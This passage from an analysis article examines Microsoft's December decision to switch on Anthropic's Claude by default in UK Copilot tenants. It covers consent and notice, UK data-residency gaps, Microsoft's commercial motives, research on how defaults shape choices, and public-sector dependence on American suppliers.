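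That is a good argument for offering Claude, but organisations that wanted the choice could already have it. To justify the new default, Microsoft also has to argue that many organisations are without Claude only because nobody has looked at the setting, which is plausible. An employee at a housing charity who would like Claude's help with a budget can't turn it on, and may not know that somebody else could. Leaving Claude off also makes a decision for that employee without asking them.

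Microsoft's second point is that Claude now comes under the same contract as the rest of Copilot. In autumn 2025, switching it on without asking would have committed customers to another company's terms, which would have been very hard to defend. Today customers have one company to hold responsible, but that may not satisfy organisations with strict internal data rules, as Directions on Microsoft warned in June.

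The change also brings the UK into line with most other countries, where Claude has been on by default since January. Australia is the closest comparison, because customers there could also have Copilot's processing done in their own country, and Australians had already raised the complaint that British customers have now. IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant* reports that John Hoy, a governance specialist, was impressed when he tested Cowork, which finished a filing job in 47 seconds that he thought would have taken three hours. But Hoy told organisations that rely on in-country processing to deal with the gap first, because "the moment a request routes to Claude, that guarantee falls away."

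Microsoft's best argument is that administrators can opt out before or after Claude is switched on. This change is easier to reverse than most changes to business software, provided somebody in the organisation knows about it.

### What Microsoft gains

Microsoft also has commercial reasons to offer Claude to more people, including its dependence on OpenAI. In *Microsoft has a new AI poster child in Anthropic*, a March opinion column in ITPro, Ross Kelly called OpenAI a liability, citing the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its lavish spending plans. Kelly argued that Microsoft's products rely so heavily on OpenAI's technology that even minor instability at OpenAI could be disastrous for Microsoft.

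Another consideration is the quality of Copilot. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel or PowerPoint, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Microsoft made Claude the preferred model in those two apps the following May, so Claude was probably part of the fix.

Anthropic also competes with Microsoft. Since May 2026 it has offered Claude features inside Excel, PowerPoint and Word, which a business can use without Copilot. In November it launched a spreadsheet, a whiteboard and a meeting assistant, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic Claude takes on MS Office, Google Workplace tools with latest update*. Business Today reported that Microsoft's shares fell more than 3.5% after the announcement before recovering part of the loss. A firm that already has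 Claude in Copilot has less reason to buy it from Anthropic.

So far few customers seem to be doing both. Inside Office, Anthropic's features have less than a tenth as many weekly users as Microsoft's paid Copilot, according to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*. The figure rests on an employee's description of internal Microsoft data, which Microsoft has not published.

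The comparison needs care because Microsoft was counting the users of a rival whose product had been available for only about six months. Microsoft claimed more than 15 million paid Copilot users early in the year, so even well under a tenth of the weekly total could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also leaves out everyone who uses Claude through Copilot. But Lamanna and Jacob Andreou, who share responsibility for Copilot, reportedly took it as a sign that Microsoft can keep its customers. If so, they are unlikely to be enabling Claude out of panic.

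Enabling Claude also has a cost for Microsoft, which pays Anthropic and wants to pay it less. Microsoft may be managing this cost by making Claude available but putting OpenAI's models first in the main apps. It can then tell customers that they have Claude without paying Anthropic for most of their requests.

These motives help explain why Microsoft would rather not wait for each administrator to ask, but they don't make the change bad for customers, who also benefit from a second supplier.

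### Silence, notice and small organisations

The obvious objection to the new rule is that it treats silence as consent. Until now, an IT manager who wanted Claude off did not have to do anything. Under the new rule, that manager will have to turn it off, but one who checked the setting last winter has no particular reason to check it again.

Microsoft could reply that all software has defaults, and that it regularly changes the models in Copilot without asking anyone. Hardly any customer would want to approve each new version of GPT. But switching on Claude sends some of the customer's data to another company, which doesn't happen when Microsoft replaces one OpenAI model with another on Azure.

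Microsoft's conduct also weakens the reply. In January it required UK customers who had already accepted Claude to opt in again because the contract had changed, but in December it will treat the remaining customers as having consented unless they object.

The complaint about notice is less persuasive. Four weeks is plenty of time to change a setting, and a firm that needs longer to consult clients or revise its risk assessment can select "No users" in the meantime.

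All this depends on somebody having read the notice. Imagine a dental practice in Exeter with nine staff, whose IT contractor visits every few months. The notice sits in an admin center that nobody at the practice opens. The manager pays for two Copilot licences to help with letters and rotas, and some of the letters concern patients' health. On 9 December, Claude becomes available to both users, and the practice's right to refuse is of little use because nobody there knows about the change.

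Microsoft could defend the default in this case. A paid Copilot licence had a list price of $30 per user per month in March, so somebody at the practice chose to buy it and would probably take some interest in how it works. Small firms also often leave their settings to an IT supplier who reads Microsoft's notices for many clients. And under an opt-in rule, the practice would probably never get Claude, however useful its staff might find it.

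Even so, people who pay for a product do not necessarily read its notices. Microsoft could have emailed the person who bought the licences, or left Claude off wherever no administrator had opened the notice. Either step would have been easy and would have answered much of the objection.

A customer that dislikes having Claude enabled without being asked can't easily leave Microsoft. *Big tech market power holds us back*, published in September by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, cites a poll in which 68% of firms said that leaving their main technology provider would be costly, disruptive or impossible. The poll covered businesses that rely on digital platforms, so the figure for all UK firms may be lower. Customers can refuse Claude far more easily than they can leave Microsoft, but they have little influence over which default Microsoft picks next.

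### Regional processing for Dublin but not for Belfast

Lamanna told European customers that they would no longer have to choose between Claude and Microsoft's regional processing commitments. According to erik365.blog, this removes an important compliance concern for many European organisations. UK customers with in-country processing still have to make that choice, so the concern remains for them even as Microsoft switches Claude on by default in the UK.

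In Microsoft's defence, it never promised UK customers local processing for Claude. Local processing also needs computing capacity in each region, which Microsoft and Anthropic may not be able to provide everywhere at once.

None of that explains why Microsoft couldn't wait to turn Claude on by default in the UK, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument. Microsoft could have left Claude off until it could process UK requests closer to the UK, and any organisation that wanted it sooner could have turned it on. Waiting would have been a real but fairly small loss for employees whose administrators had never looked at the setting, since they would have kept OpenAI's models.

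### How strongly defaults shape choices

The dispute matters more if the default sways administrators' decisions, and research suggests that defaults sway many people. The standard summary is *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that combines 58 datasets from earlier studies, covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-in version of a choice, where people had to act to get something, with an opt-out version, where they got it unless they objected.

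People chose the option more often when it was the default. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of the typical spread in people's responses, which researchers conventionally call a medium-sized effect. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the default raised the share of people who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points. If 40 people in 100 would opt in to something, an effect of that size would leave 67 with it under an opt-out rule.

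The results varied widely around that average. In 46 of the 58 results, people clearly chose the option more often when it was the default. Ten showed no significant effect, and in the other two, people chose the option less often.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why some defaults work better than others. People may read a default as a recommendation, see it as the existing arrangement, or find it easier to leave alone. Two trained raters scored how far each explanation applied to each study's design. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the existing arrangement. Ease made no measurable difference, though few studies varied how hard it was to opt out.

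Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, challenged a large meta-analysis that had reported a respectable average effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that later re-analyses found that little of this effect might remain after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias in the studies of defaults. If anything, they found that studies with large effects were missing, but they warned that their test was unreliable when results varied so much.

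The time people have to decide may matter more here. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or no advantage when they had longer.

These findings are hard to apply to administrators. People in the studies mostly chose for themselves, whereas an administrator chooses for a whole organisation and may have to justify the decision to a manager, a lawyer or a client. An administrator can also spend weeks on the question and ask colleagues. All of this should weaken the default's effect. A suspicious administrator may even react against the default, since one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found that defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them.

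But people in an experiment see the choice. The dental practice in Exeter never does, and four weeks' notice doesn't help someone who hasn't read it. Nearly all organisations like that will end up with whatever Microsoft picks, so the default affects them much more strongly than the average in the research. It probably matters least in large organisations with a compliance team and most in small ones without IT staff.

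The 27 points can't predict how much people will use Claude, either. The December change decides whether Claude is available, and Copilot's preferred model is then a second default for each employee. Figures from Australia or Japan would be a much better guide for British customers than any experiment on organ donors. Microsoft can presumably see how many tenants in those countries turned Claude off after January, and it could publish the number.

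However, one such experiment, described in *The Limits of Defaults*, suggests an alternative. In it, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Microsoft could similarly have asked each administrator to choose at their next sign-in, and left Claude off until they did. If administrators like Claude as much as those participants liked the idea of donating, Microsoft would lose few of the ones it reached compared with switching Claude on by default. It would also lose the organisations where nobody signs in, whose agreement is most in doubt.

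### What an organisation loses by refusing

Organisations gave up more by refusing Claude in early summer than they do now. Cowork, which Lamanna called the fastest-growing feature in the history of Microsoft's early-access programme, had no OpenAI option when it became generally available, according to ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. An OpenAI model now has first place in Cowork, so an organisation can probably refuse Claude and still use it.

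Refusing Claude still means losing some things, such as any features that Microsoft still runs only on Claude. Before refusing, an administrator should check which of those features staff already use. In many organisations, staff will not be using any of them, because Claude has been off.

If Claude is off, employees also lose the chance to try a second model when the first does badly. For example, if an analyst at a water company gets a muddled forecast from an OpenAI model, the analyst has to rewrite the request or do the work by hand, rather than running the same request through Claude and comparing the answers. How much this matters depends on the task and on which company most recently released the better model, so an organisation that refuses Claude in December may want to reconsider in the spring.

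Staff may also work around a refusal. Someone who likes Claude and can't get it in Copilot may paste a contract into a personal Claude account, where neither Microsoft's terms nor the employer's controls apply. An organisation that refuses Claude to protect its data should tell staff why and what they may use instead. Otherwise it could have less control over its data than if it had left Claude on.

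### Government, the NHS and American suppliers

Public bodies face the same decision, often with more sensitive data. Many already know Copilot. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in a trial at the end of 2024, and a later NHS trial covered more than 30,000 staff, but these figures are a poor guide to how many people have a licence today. Microsoft is also one of 12 technology companies among the government's 36 "strategic suppliers", which deal with the government through named officials. Capita is the only British firm of the 12, according to techUK's *Only one of the government’s 12 key tech suppliers is UK-based* (2026).

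In the public sector, it may be less obvious than in a private firm who decides whether to enable Claude. Many NHS organisations in England share one tenant run by a central team, so a hospital's own IT staff may not control the setting. A government department or council with its own tenant can decide for itself, but should first check whether central government or its sector has issued instructions on Claude or on new AI suppliers.

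Reliance on American technology was already a political issue when news of the change broke. In June a committee of MPs warned that dependence on a few American companies, including Microsoft, had created dangerous levels of lock-in. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that the MPs also raised the possibility that the US could access data under the CLOUD Act.

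IPPR measured that reliance in *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, published on 11 November, the day after the first report about Claude in the UK. It examined £19.2 billion of public spending with the 150 largest technology suppliers in 2024–25. Firms with headquarters in the UK received 42% of the money, but much of that went to resellers, which often pass on products made in the United States. The share fell to 15% when IPPR excluded resellers and firms with foreign owners or a largely foreign workforce. American companies received almost twice as much as those of all other foreign countries combined.

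Constantin mentioned this finding alongside the news about Claude, and the two are related. Both show that the public sector buys much of its technology from American companies and has limited influence over how they run it. When one of these companies changes a default, thousands of British organisations have to respond within weeks.

However, the finding has very little bearing on the change itself. IPPR's data covers 2024–25, before Claude arrived in Copilot. It measures spending, while the objections to the December change concern where data goes and who agreed to send it. It doesn't show how much public bodies spend on Copilot, or how many of them have Claude. The new default also won't move work from a British supplier to an American one, since a council that refuses Claude would still use Microsoft's software with OpenAI's models.

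IPPR's argument about access is more relevant. *Who owns the future?* (New Statesman, 2026) describes how US export controls on Anthropic earlier this year briefly cut off users around the world from its most capable models. The December change won't turn on models of that class, so a similar episode might not affect the ordinary Claude models in Copilot. Still, it shows the limits of Microsoft's argument for having several suppliers. A hospital with both Claude and GPT has a backup if one company's service fails, but not if the US government restricts both.

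IPPR doesn't think Britain can solve this by building everything itself, so it wants the government to buy technology as a single customer and include the right to switch suppliers in its contracts. Before accepting the new default, a single buyer for the whole public sector could also ask Microsoft to process Claude requests in the UK. Microsoft would find that buyer much harder to ignore than one council.
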